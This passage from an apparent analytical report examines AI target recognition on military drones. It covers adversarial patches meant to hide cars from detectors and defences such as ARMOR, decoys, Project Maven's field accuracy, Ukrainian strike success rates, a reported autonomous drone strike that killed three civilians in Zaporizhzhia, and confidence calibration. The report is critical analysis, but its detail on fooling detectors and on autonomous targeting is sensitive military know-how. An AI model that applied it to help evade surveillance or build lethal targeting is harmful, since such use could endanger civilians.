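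In Woo and Lee's simulation, patterns around a car lowered its score by 85.5% on average, compared with 73% for patterns on the roof. Outdoors, the roof patterns worked better. They lowered the score of a grey car parked in the sun by 75%, compared with 57% for patterns around it. For a white car, the reductions were 71% for roof patterns and 25% for patterns around it.

Woo and Lee suggest that patterns on the ground work by changing the car's surroundings, so a slightly different angle or a small error in placement weakens them, while a pattern on the roof moves with the car. This is plausible, but the direct comparison used two cars parked in one street. The white car kept 75% of its score in the car park even with a pattern on its roof, so where the car is parked may matter as much as where the pattern is placed.

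The 2026 study by Woo and Lee adds new simulations, including one with patterns on only two sides of the car, but no new outdoor test. Its table of outdoor results repeats the numbers from Du and colleagues and credits them. Du and colleagues had already found that patterns around the car did best in simulation and worse outdoors. Even in simulation, the best placement depends on the measure: patterns around the car lowered the score most, but patterns on the roof lowered mAP slightly further, to 6.0 instead of 7.5.

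Both studies gave the attacker large advantages. The researchers knew every parameter of the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Du and colleagues also optimised their patterns on images of the same street and car park where they later tested them. Woo and Lee acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one detector and a few cars and places.

### An outdoor test that failed

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set the attacker a harder task. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used a drone to record 22 videos of a Jeep on a desert property in California, mostly from about 120 m up. In some videos, there were printed patterns on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. The team then ran four versions of the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN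 on the footage.

The patterns had worked well when added digitally to earlier drone images of a military vehicle. A large pattern lowered the detector's mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle but also reported many objects inside the pattern, so the pattern worked more like a decoy than camouflage.

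The team found no frame in the desert footage in which a printed pattern worked as intended. The detector did not respond to the pattern on the Jeep's roof and kept reporting the Jeep, sometimes as a "haul truck". Close-up phone pictures of the same prints produced many false detections, so the printing was apparently not at fault. Patterns inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked.

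Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale made the patterns ineffective. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth removed its effect, and so did shrinking the image around it. The printed patterns were much smaller relative to the scene than the digital ones.

They conclude that such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with current methods. That conclusion is broad for a test of one Jeep on one property. They optimised only one of their patterns to withstand changes of scale, and they judged the footage partly by eye. Du and colleagues optimised theirs to withstand several changes of view and filmed them from closer. A newer outdoor test by Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, supports Du and colleagues' findings. A printed pattern on the roof of a car in a street lowered YOLOv3's average score to 0.01, whereas undisguised cars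 in the study's digital tests averaged 0.83.

Patches should be less effective when seen from greater heights. In the earlier example of a photograph taken from 100 m and shrunk to 640 pixels wide, a car roof 1.3 m wide spans fewer than six pixels, too few to preserve much of a pattern. A small detector could still find more than half of the cars at that size, judging by the recall curve that Becker and colleagues measured. At some heights, then, a drone can probably detect cars that a roof pattern no longer hides. Flying lower or keeping the full resolution helps the drone find more cars, but it also captures the pattern in more detail.

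### Does a patch work on an unknown detector?

An attacker rarely knows which detector a drone carries, so the next best option is to optimise a pattern against a public model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the drone's detector.

A pattern designed to fool one model transfers well to a closely related one. Wang and colleagues optimised a pattern for car roofs against a version of YOLOv3 trained on general aerial images of cars, then tested it on a copy fine-tuned on local images. In the street, the copy's average score for the cars fell from 0.96 to 0.36. In drone images of a car park, it fell from 0.94 to 0.55, whereas a random pattern left it at 0.93. Fine-tuning a public model on local footage doesn't remove the weakness.

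The same pattern had much less effect on YOLOv11n, a newer and far smaller detector. Its average score fell from 0.66 to 0.55, which is still above the usual threshold. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a random pattern on this detector, so covering the roof may itself explain part of the drop. The result comes from one pattern and one pair of models, and it doesn't show that newer detectors are safe from a patch optimised against them.

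Other results are mixed on whether patterns made to fool one detector also fool others. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that patterns placed around objects transfer well between several aerial detectors. Adhikari and colleagues cite work on hiding people in which patterns made for YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN. Du and colleagues cite other work in which patterns transferred poorly between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, and even from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3.

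A patch also has to work on new images. Patterns optimised on low-resolution pictures usually do badly in high-resolution driving scenes, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). Woo and Lee cite a study in which differences between cameras strongly affected how reliably a patch worked. The outdoor tests by Du, Hartnett and Wang and their colleagues used only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so they do not show how well a printed patch works on the transformer detectors that did best on military footage.

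CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision models, so an opponent trying to deceive a drone might guess the right family of detector. But it also reports that they encrypt the onboard software, which makes a captured drone harder to study, and that they favour small models, which are quick to retrain.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) judged many attempts to hide objects with adversarial attacks infeasible in practice, partly because of the knowledge an attacker needs. Their RAND study for the US military, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, points to established methods that don't rely on fooling a particular model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker who can get into the computer system often has more practical options than an adversarial pattern.

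### Defences that change the training

In adversarial training, engineers optimise patterns to fool a detector as it learns, and train it on the results. This can make the detector much less accurate on normal images. Wang and colleagues cite one whose mAP on such images fell by 36%. When they tried adversarial training on their own small set of aerial images, it was unstable and worked badly.

Their alternative, ARMOR, puts random patterns rather than optimised ones on the cars in the training images, so that the detector learns to recognise a car whose roof is partly covered. For part of the training it also blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector relies less on the background. The table shows the average score for the cars, first without a pattern, then with one made for the original detector, and finally with one made for the detector in that row.

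| Scene and detector | No pattern | Made for the original | Made for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, original YOLOv3 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Street, fine-tuned on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Street, ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Car park, original YOLOv3 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Car park, fine-tuned on local images | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Car park, ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

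The last column shows the hardest test, because the attacker knows the defended detector. Wang and colleagues also tried five variations of this attack in the street. The strongest lowered ARMOR's average score to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, so the defence weakens an informed attack but does not stop it.

ARMOR's advantage is much smaller when measured by average precision. When the attacker knew the detector, ARMOR had an average precision of 0.97 in the street, and the fine-tuned detector had 0.95. The fine-tuned detector still ranked nearly all the cars above everything else in the images, but its scores were too low to pass a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have recovered many of the cars. Lowering the threshold is easier in this test than in a real flight, because the 63 test images came from the same fixed camera as the training images and contained few things that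 could cause false alarms at low scores.

ARMOR needs no extra labels, and the finished detector runs as fast as before. However, it is less accurate on cars without a pattern, by an amount that varies. The average score for these cars fell by only 0.04 in the street and the car park. But when Wang and colleagues filmed palm-sized toy cars with motion blur, ARMOR averaged 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. When the toys had a printed pattern, ARMOR did better, scoring 0.59 against 0.23.

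ARMOR also worked against printed patterns on real cars, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector. In all the printed tests, though, the attacker had optimised the pattern against the original YOLOv3. Only the tests on digital images included an attacker who knew the defence.

Wang and colleagues compared ARMOR with three defences that add a step around an ordinary detector. One compresses the image to blur the pattern, one searches for suspicious regions and covers them, and one combines the results from many noisy copies of the image. With these defences, the average score under the strongest attack was between 0.14 and 0.30. The attacker had optimised that pattern against the fine-tuned detector without knowing about the added step. An attacker who knew about it could do at least as well, so these figures probably overstate how well the three defences work.

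Using many noisy copies is also too slow for most drones, since Wang and colleagues put the cost at thousands of runs per frame.

### Finding the patch instead of the car

A pattern that hides a car may itself be easy to find. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) inserted ten patches from earlier research into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. It found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.999.

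He then made 24 new patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses in VisDrone images, some of them partly transparent or less colourful so that they would stand out less. On average, the patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of them scored an average F1 of 0.68 on the full set, so the patches were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them. The patches that hid vehicles best were often among the easiest to detect. Since there is normally something under a patch, finding the patch reveals the vehicle.

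Two black-and-white patches were an exception, with the patch detector scoring only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. It had not trained on either, and Van Etten suspects that they differed too much from the patches it had trained on. One of them had lowered the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25, the largest drop from any patch. Van Etten did not optimise any of his patches to evade the patch detector, but an attacker who knew about it could deliberately look for patches it misses.

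A patch detector would produce more false alarms in use than in this test. Almost no real cars carry a patch, so even a few market awnings or advertisements mistaken for patches could outnumber the patches it correctly finds. Running a second network on every frame also takes time and power.

Even when the software finds and covers a patch, the detector can still miss the car. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the software searched for suspicious regions but found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch had been covered.

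### Checking with other sensors and over time

Several sensors should be harder to fool than one, because a single pattern would have to work on all of them. A thermal camera records heat, so the colours that fool an ordinary camera may barely show up in its image. As at dusk, the second camera helps only if the system accepts a detection from either one. If both have to agree, fooling one is enough to prevent a detection. This benefit is inferred from how the sensors work, and measuring it would require a test in which an attacker tries to fool both cameras.

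Comparing frames over time may be of limited help, because a patch stays on the car and is likely to cause the same miss in frame after frame. Changing the drone's height or angle is more useful, because the pattern may stop working at the new scale. A tracker that also uses low-scoring boxes could keep following a car it found before the patch took effect. Woo and Lee recommend checking video for unusual responses across frames but did not test the idea. They also cite research on printed patches that disrupt both tracking and detection, so an attacker who expects such checks can target them too.

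### Decoys

A decoy works by looking like a real target, not by exploiting a quirk of one network. A new detector may therefore report a convincing dummy truck as a truck, just as the old one did. In a sense the detector is right, because its label describes only appearance.

Decoys are hard to filter out by looking again. Suppose someone adds 50 dummies that the detector cannot tell from real trucks to the district in the earlier example, which has 50 military trucks among 10,000 vehicles. On the first pass, the detector reports about 45 real trucks, 45 dummies and 199 other vehicles. The share of correct reports falls only from 18% to 16%, because false alarms were already common. A second, independent look removes nearly all the other vehicles but leaves about 40 real trucks and 40 dummies. The share of correct reports is then 48%, compared with 91% without the dummies, and more looks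 of the same kind cannot raise it above half.

A detector can tell a real truck from a dummy only by evidence that differs between them. A thermal camera may show that a supposed truck is no warmer than its surroundings, but that is also true of a real truck that has been parked all night. Training on pictures of dummies helps if they differ from real trucks in a way the camera can record from the drone's distance, but it may also make the detector reject some real trucks.

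One key finding of CSIS's 2025 report on Ukraine is that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. The finding comes with no detection rate or named test. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American defence manufacturers, some of which have a stake in the finding, so it is best read as a claim by people who use or sell the software. It could still be true of particular decoys, for example if a company has trained its model on many pictures of them.

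According to the same finding, the software also needs continual new data from the battlefield as opponents refine their methods of evasion. Its success against current decoys is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against later ones.

Russian forces apparently think decoys are worth the effort. In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that they were building false firing positions with mannequins in occupied territory to distract machine-vision drones (*росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported the same tactic for the Polish broadcaster TVP. These reports are evidence of what the soldiers intend. Testing whether the tactic works would require counting how often the drones' software identifies a mannequin as a person, and how often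 an operator then agrees.

Software could counter decoys by discarding figures that never move, but it would also discard people whom the law protects, such as wounded soldiers or civilians in hiding, if they stayed still.

### Camouflage and concealment

Later, however, CSIS's report lists difficulty in tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets among the limitations that slow the wider use of AI. This doesn't strictly contradict the key finding, because software may spot a badly hidden vehicle that a tired operator overlooks and still lose a well-hidden one as it moves between trees. But both statements come from the same kind of interviews, and a buyer can't learn from either how much a camouflage net reduces recall.

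The random patterns in the patch experiments give a rough idea of how ordinary camouflage affects a detector, since they cover part of an object but aren't designed to fool a network. Adhikari and colleagues compare theirs to a camouflage net. In their tests, covering a small part of an aircraft hardly affected the detector, while covering a larger part roughly halved its average precision. In Woo and Lee's simulation, random patterns on car roofs lowered mAP by almost two thirds. Real nets probably make detection harder still, because they match the colours of the ground and cover the vehicle's outline.

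Concealment that wasn't designed to fool a detector can be just as effective. In Venkat and Anjali's test flights, ordinary clothes hid a motionless person from the detector.

Adhikari and colleagues argue that a patch can be more practical than a net for aircraft and ships, which are hard to cover quickly and may still show their outlines under a net. Against a known detector, their small patch was far more effective than an equal area of noise. A net works better against an unknown detector or a person looking at the picture, because it hides information that any observer would need.

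## What do field trials and use in war show?

In the few field trials with published results, recognition software did much worse than its users wanted, often because the site looked different from the training footage. The best-known figures from the war in Ukraine measure how often drones reach a target that a person has already chosen. Reports on drones that choose their own targets describe tests and one fatal strike, but give no error rates.

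### Project Maven's first deployments

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. The software ran on computers on the ground and drew labelled boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in the video. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* described an early trial that December with a small ScanEagle drone. The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and around 80% after just over a week and several updates.

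The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location had more scrub and fewer buildings, as well as animals that were missing from some of the training videos. He considered the first five days of a deployment essential for adjusting the software to the location.

Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless in 2017 and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. They later got some use out of it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that the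 software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees as people.

Software can have an accuracy of 80% even when most of its detections are wrong. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also reports 90 rocks and bushes as vehicles. Its recall is 80%, but 53% of its detections are wrong. Government Executive does not explain how the team calculated its percentages.

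### Maven against human analysts

The most quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A 2026 Air Force Times article cites the same report and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

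New terrain had a similar effect. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson says that in Ukraine the models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had their suppliers retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but this took time, and Manson points out that an army most needs the software to work in the opening days of a war.

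Comparing the software's 60% with the analysts' 84% understates the software's value in one way, because analysts can identify only what they look at. Before Maven, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. If analysts have time for a third of the video and find 84% of the objects in it, they find 28% of all the objects, while software that processes all the video finds 60%. The software can also be faster. *Point, click, destroy* describes a planned drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second.

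The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. Over 100 square kilometres, an analyst who spent ten seconds on each of the 1,000 false detections would need almost three hours to reject them. One officer told Manson he approved the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approving detections that quickly leaves little protection against automation bias.

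All these figures are out of date. The 2017 software predates most of the detectors in this report, and the comparison with analysts is at least two years old. No newer one appears to be public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) says the performance of the platform built around the software has improved dramatically since 2024, but its figures measure speed and volume, not how many targets the software or the staff identified correctly. The platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq.

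*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in those exercises noticed the algorithms doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve them. The soldiers could do this because the software still worked well enough for them to see the decline and the developers were available to help.

Most of Maven's results come from computers on the ground. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that recognition on board American drones "has not been successful". Maven's developers adapted their models to run on drones and trained them on many images of Chinese ships. The models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but fitting them to many types of drone was hard, suppliers delivered late, and some companies preferred their own software. The failure was therefore partly organisational, and it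 doesn't show that onboard recognition is impossible.

### A field test with a stated requirement

*Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021) describes a test with clearer rules than any in the Maven reports. Clark, a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested SPOTR, a commercial program meant to warn small special operations teams of people and weapons nearby. The project required it to detect 90% of people at 300 m and 90% of weapons at 200 m in daylight, with distance measured in a straight line from the drone to the object.

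| Test | People: distance for 90% detection | Weapons: distance for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 300 m | 200 m |
| Simulation, ample computing power | 60 m | Not reported |
| Simulation, onboard computer | 20–35 m | 0–10 m |
| Field, onboard computer | 25–30 m | 10–15 m |

In the field, the software reached the required accuracy only at about a tenth of the required distance. In open ground, it could still detect people at roughly 40 m, but less accurately. Among scrub and trees, where shadows also reduced its accuracy, it lost people even from 20 m away, and the drone had to descend to 10 m to detect weapons.

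Clark attributes part of the shortfall to the wide-angle camera and suggests adding a narrower one. At 300 m, a lens with ten times the magnification would put as many pixels on a person as the original did at 30 m, but it would also cover only as much ground, so the team would have to know where to point it. The field test involved only three people and two weapons, and the software is five years old. A newer detector would probably do better, but it would still have to find people among trees.

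*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article on the trade site Defense One, describes another American test, in which an experimental program for recognising missiles did well under perfect conditions. According to a general, Daniel Simpson, a small change in conditions cut its success rate to about 25%. The article gives no other field trial statistics. Air Force Times reports that Simpson blamed the training data and not the algorithm.

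### What the Ukrainian success rates measure

In its 2025 report on the war in Ukraine, CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the rate at which drones successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Like the report's finding on decoys, these figures are based on interviews with officials and manufacturers. CSIS does not say how many flights they cover or describe a test.

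CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times the chance of success, but the ranges it gives imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The gain also depends on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. For a skilled pilot, a success rate of 70–80% would be about double.

A large improvement is still plausible, because onboard guidance keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS also reports that forces now often need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. A success rate of 10–20% implies five to ten drones per hit, and a rate of 70–80% implies fewer than two. The success rates and drone counts therefore agree, but that may be because they come from the same people.

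But the guidance takes over only after the operator has confirmed a target, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the target was the right one. If the operator mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military one and the drone hits it, the flight counts as a success. Operators also count a strike as a hit if it lands within what CSIS calls a "reasonable" radius, which may include striking a tank but missing its weak points.

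On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites reports that US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and that former officials blamed people, not AI. If those reports are right, the missile worked as intended and the error lay in the choice of target, which better guidance would not have corrected.

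CSIS also reports that the distance at which software can recognise targets has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. That is much farther than in Clark's test, but Clark measured the distance at which the software found 90% of people, whereas CSIS does not give the share of targets recognised at 1 km or the number of false alarms. A tank is also far larger than a person. Some of the gain could come from better cameras, because with an unchanged camera an object at 1 km is less than a third as wide in pixels as it is at 300 m.

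Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a more modest estimate. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is one person's estimate, but he has no obvious commercial reason to understate it. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians.

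### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men aged 41 and 48. In a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that no pilot was guiding the drone. According to drone experts and Ukrainian military officials, people had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

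The evidence for this account varies in strength.

| Claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of this kind carried a small Nvidia computer | Photographs of the computers in two recovered drones | Times reporters, with Nvidia identifying the part |
| No operator controlled them by radio | No antennas in the wreckage and no radio signals in flight | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
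| The software had learned to recognise objects such as propane tanks | Code on an unencrypted computer | Ukrainian officials |
| The fatal drone was trying to hit propane tanks | Inference from its destination and the code | Drone experts and Ukrainian military officials |

Meduza, a Russian-language news site, points out in its summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), that the original article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode.

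A computer and a camera do not prove that a drone chooses its own target. The same computer stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the view below to stay on course. A drone that flew to a fixed point in this way would also need no antenna. The code would show whether the drone chose its target or flew to a fixed point, but the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of it. The officials had direct access to the equipment, but they belong to one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that the Nvidia computer was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

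If the officials' account is correct, at least two things led to the deaths. First, the drone failed to reach its target. Hitting a wall suggests a fault in navigation or flight control, though nobody has published a finding about the cause. There is no evidence that the software mistook the wall, or Bubynets, for a propane tank. A drone whose detector had a perfect benchmark score could crash in the same way.

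Second, people chose to send the drone to a petrol station. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, for reasons that remain unclear. If the drone had worked perfectly, its software would have detected the right class of object, and it would have exploded at propane tanks where civilians buy fuel, possibly killing more people. Greater accuracy protects civilians only if the people who select the target classes and the destination are trying to avoid harming them.

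The lack of an operator may also have mattered, because nobody could call off the attack when people came into view. But an operator who had set out to hit a petrol station might not have called it off.

### Tests on both sides

The strike was apparently part of a series. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Investigators had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before the July attack. The drone in the fatal strike flew in a group of about six.

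Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its armed forces were also testing AI that selects targets independently, in attacks on Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that no deaths had been reported from those attacks. Fedorov was describing his own side's programme, so there is less reason to doubt that the tests exist. But the absence of reported deaths in occupied territory does not mean that the software made no mistakes.

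These accounts show that both sides are now trying to remove the operator from the choice of target, a change from CSIS's 2025 report, which found no full autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine. They do not show how well the software chooses. To calculate an error rate, investigators would need to know how many drones flew, what each one attacked and what else was in view. They cannot get this from wreckage, because they learn most from drones that failed to explode, and those may differ from the ones that worked.

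Manson reports that the United States has also sent early versions of two such weapons to the region for trials: an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an explosive-laden jet ski called Whiplash. In her podcast interview, she describes an argument for accepting less accurate software at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave a war zone, nearly everything that remains is hostile. The argument depends on the proportion of vessels that are hostile. Suppose that nine of every ten vessels in an area are hostile, and that a poor detector reports 90% of those but also 30% of the others. About 96% of its reports would be correct. In the earlier district with 50 military trucks among 10,000 vehicles, only about 1.5% of the same detector's reports would be correct. The argument fails if fishing boats have stayed behind, and the software may also misidentify the attacker's own ships.

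### Do these weapons err less than unguided ones?

Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. As Kramer summarises their case, an artillery shell or an unguided bomb has no information about what it will hit, while a weapon with a camera can at least make a decision before it strikes, even if the decision is sometimes wrong. One member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he witnessed in 2011. Another claimed that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had adopted Maven's software on its drones sooner.

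The argument that these drones put fewer people at risk is strongest when a person has already chosen the target. Suppose an army would need 20 shells to destroy a truck beside a farmhouse, and most of them would land elsewhere on the farm. If the army would otherwise have fired those shells, using one drone that steers into the truck would endanger far fewer people, even if the drone sometimes misses.

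A drone that searches for its own target can attack anything that resembles it, anywhere in the area it covers, whereas a stray shell usually lands fairly near where it was aimed. In the district with 50 military trucks, only 18% of the original detector's first reports were correct. A drone that attacked the first vehicle it reported would hit the wrong one about four times in five, even if it steered precisely.

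An unguided bomb is not always the right comparison for an autonomous drone, because commanders who lack autonomous drones may use piloted ones or not attack at all. A weapon with a camera will turn away from people near the target only if it can detect them and someone has programmed it to turn away when it does. In Zaporizhzhia, the reported code concerned what to strike.

Opponents, including rights groups and the Red Cross, object that weapons without human control may fail to distinguish civilians from fighters and leave machines to decide what is a legitimate target. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that software could save lives by spotting civilians whom people miss, but considers automation's overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because it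 may lead to more strikes, a risk Shereshevsky also warns about. Settling the question would require records of civilian deaths from comparable attacks with automated and non-automated weapons, including attacks that would not have happened without automation.

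## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Software can often estimate how reliable its detections are, but only in conditions like those in which engineers checked it. It is much worse at recognising when it has missed something. Some of the most useful warnings come from outside the detector, such as a light reading that shows it is too dark to search.

### What a confidence score means

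A confidence score looks like a probability because of how the software calculates it. The network's last layer produces a raw number for each class, which can take any value. A common formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score for a class = e^(its raw number) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all classes

If a network's raw numbers for "truck", "van" and "car" are 3, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A network that produced 6, 2 and 0 would rank the classes in the same order, but "truck" would score 0.98. The formula doesn't ensure that either score matches how often such objects are trucks. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example of a network that separates pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals and whose scores are too close to 0 and 1.

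Calibration is how well the scores match the detector's actual accuracy. To measure it, engineers run the detector on labelled images, sort its detections into bins by score, and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct detections. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 detections.

| Score | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
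| 0.5–0.7 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.12. Someone who will act only on a probability above 91%, as in the earlier example, might act on detections in the top bin, although only 85% of them are correct.

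A detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still produce scores that don't separate correct detections from wrong ones. If it gave every detection a score of 0.5 and was right half the time, its ECE would be zero. ECE is also an average, so it can hide poor calibration in some cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that detectors are generally worse calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle.

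For small objects, measured calibration depends heavily on what counts as a correct detection. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in thermal images taken by drones at 60 to 130 m. For a person whose box is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a detection two pixels too far right and one too far down has an IoU (overlap with the true box) of 0.30. It counts as wrong, although it is plainly on the person. A training method meant to improve calibration, but which judged boxes by IoU, raised the calibration error in all three groups of images, for example from 0.069 to 0.076. Judging boxes by their distance from the true box gave lower errors than judging them by IoU.

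Engineers usually correct bad calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by the same value, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the raw numbers 6, 2 and 0 become 3, 1 and 0, and the score for "truck" falls from 0.98 to 0.84. Engineers choose the T that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images.

A value of T that fits one place may not fit another. In a new setting, a detector can become overconfident or underconfident, and the error can vary with object class and size, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). This is hard to correct without labelled images from the new setting. In the earlier search-and-rescue tests, simulated muddy water made YOLO11 underconfident. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested software that predicts from camera images whether a system will stay safe. Standard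 corrections worked less well when the images were dark or blurred. The error fell when the correction included a measure of how unusual each image was.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Some methods check each image separately, for example by using the network's highest score or measuring how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Other methods test statistically whether a batch of recent images, as a whole, differs from the training data.

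Almansour and Tonguz tried both kinds on aerial photographs, using networks that classify scenes rather than find objects. They measured the single-image methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In their main test, six methods scored between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the methods misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. A drone using such a method would either warn about most ordinary images or fail to warn about most unfamiliar ones.

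Batch methods generally did better, and one worked well with only 16 images. But a drone that takes a photograph every four seconds needs about a minute to collect 16, and at 15 m/s it flies almost a kilometre in that time. It could collect 16 video frames in half a second, but they would be nearly the same picture, so one odd field might produce the same test result as a change across the whole region.

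Detecting unfamiliar images is also different from detecting errors. The network in the main test still named 84% of the unfamiliar scenes correctly, so a perfect alarm for unfamiliarity would mostly have flagged correct answers. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also fail on inputs well within the range of its training data, for instance because it never properly learned a particular traffic sign.

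### Disagreement between models

Engineers can run several detectors on the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This works only if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 40% of hikers. If their misses are independent, exactly one of them finds the hiker in 48% of cases, and the disagreement can prompt a closer look. If they miss the same hikers, they never disagree, so nothing flags the 40% they miss. Models with the same design and training data are especially likely to share errors, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*.

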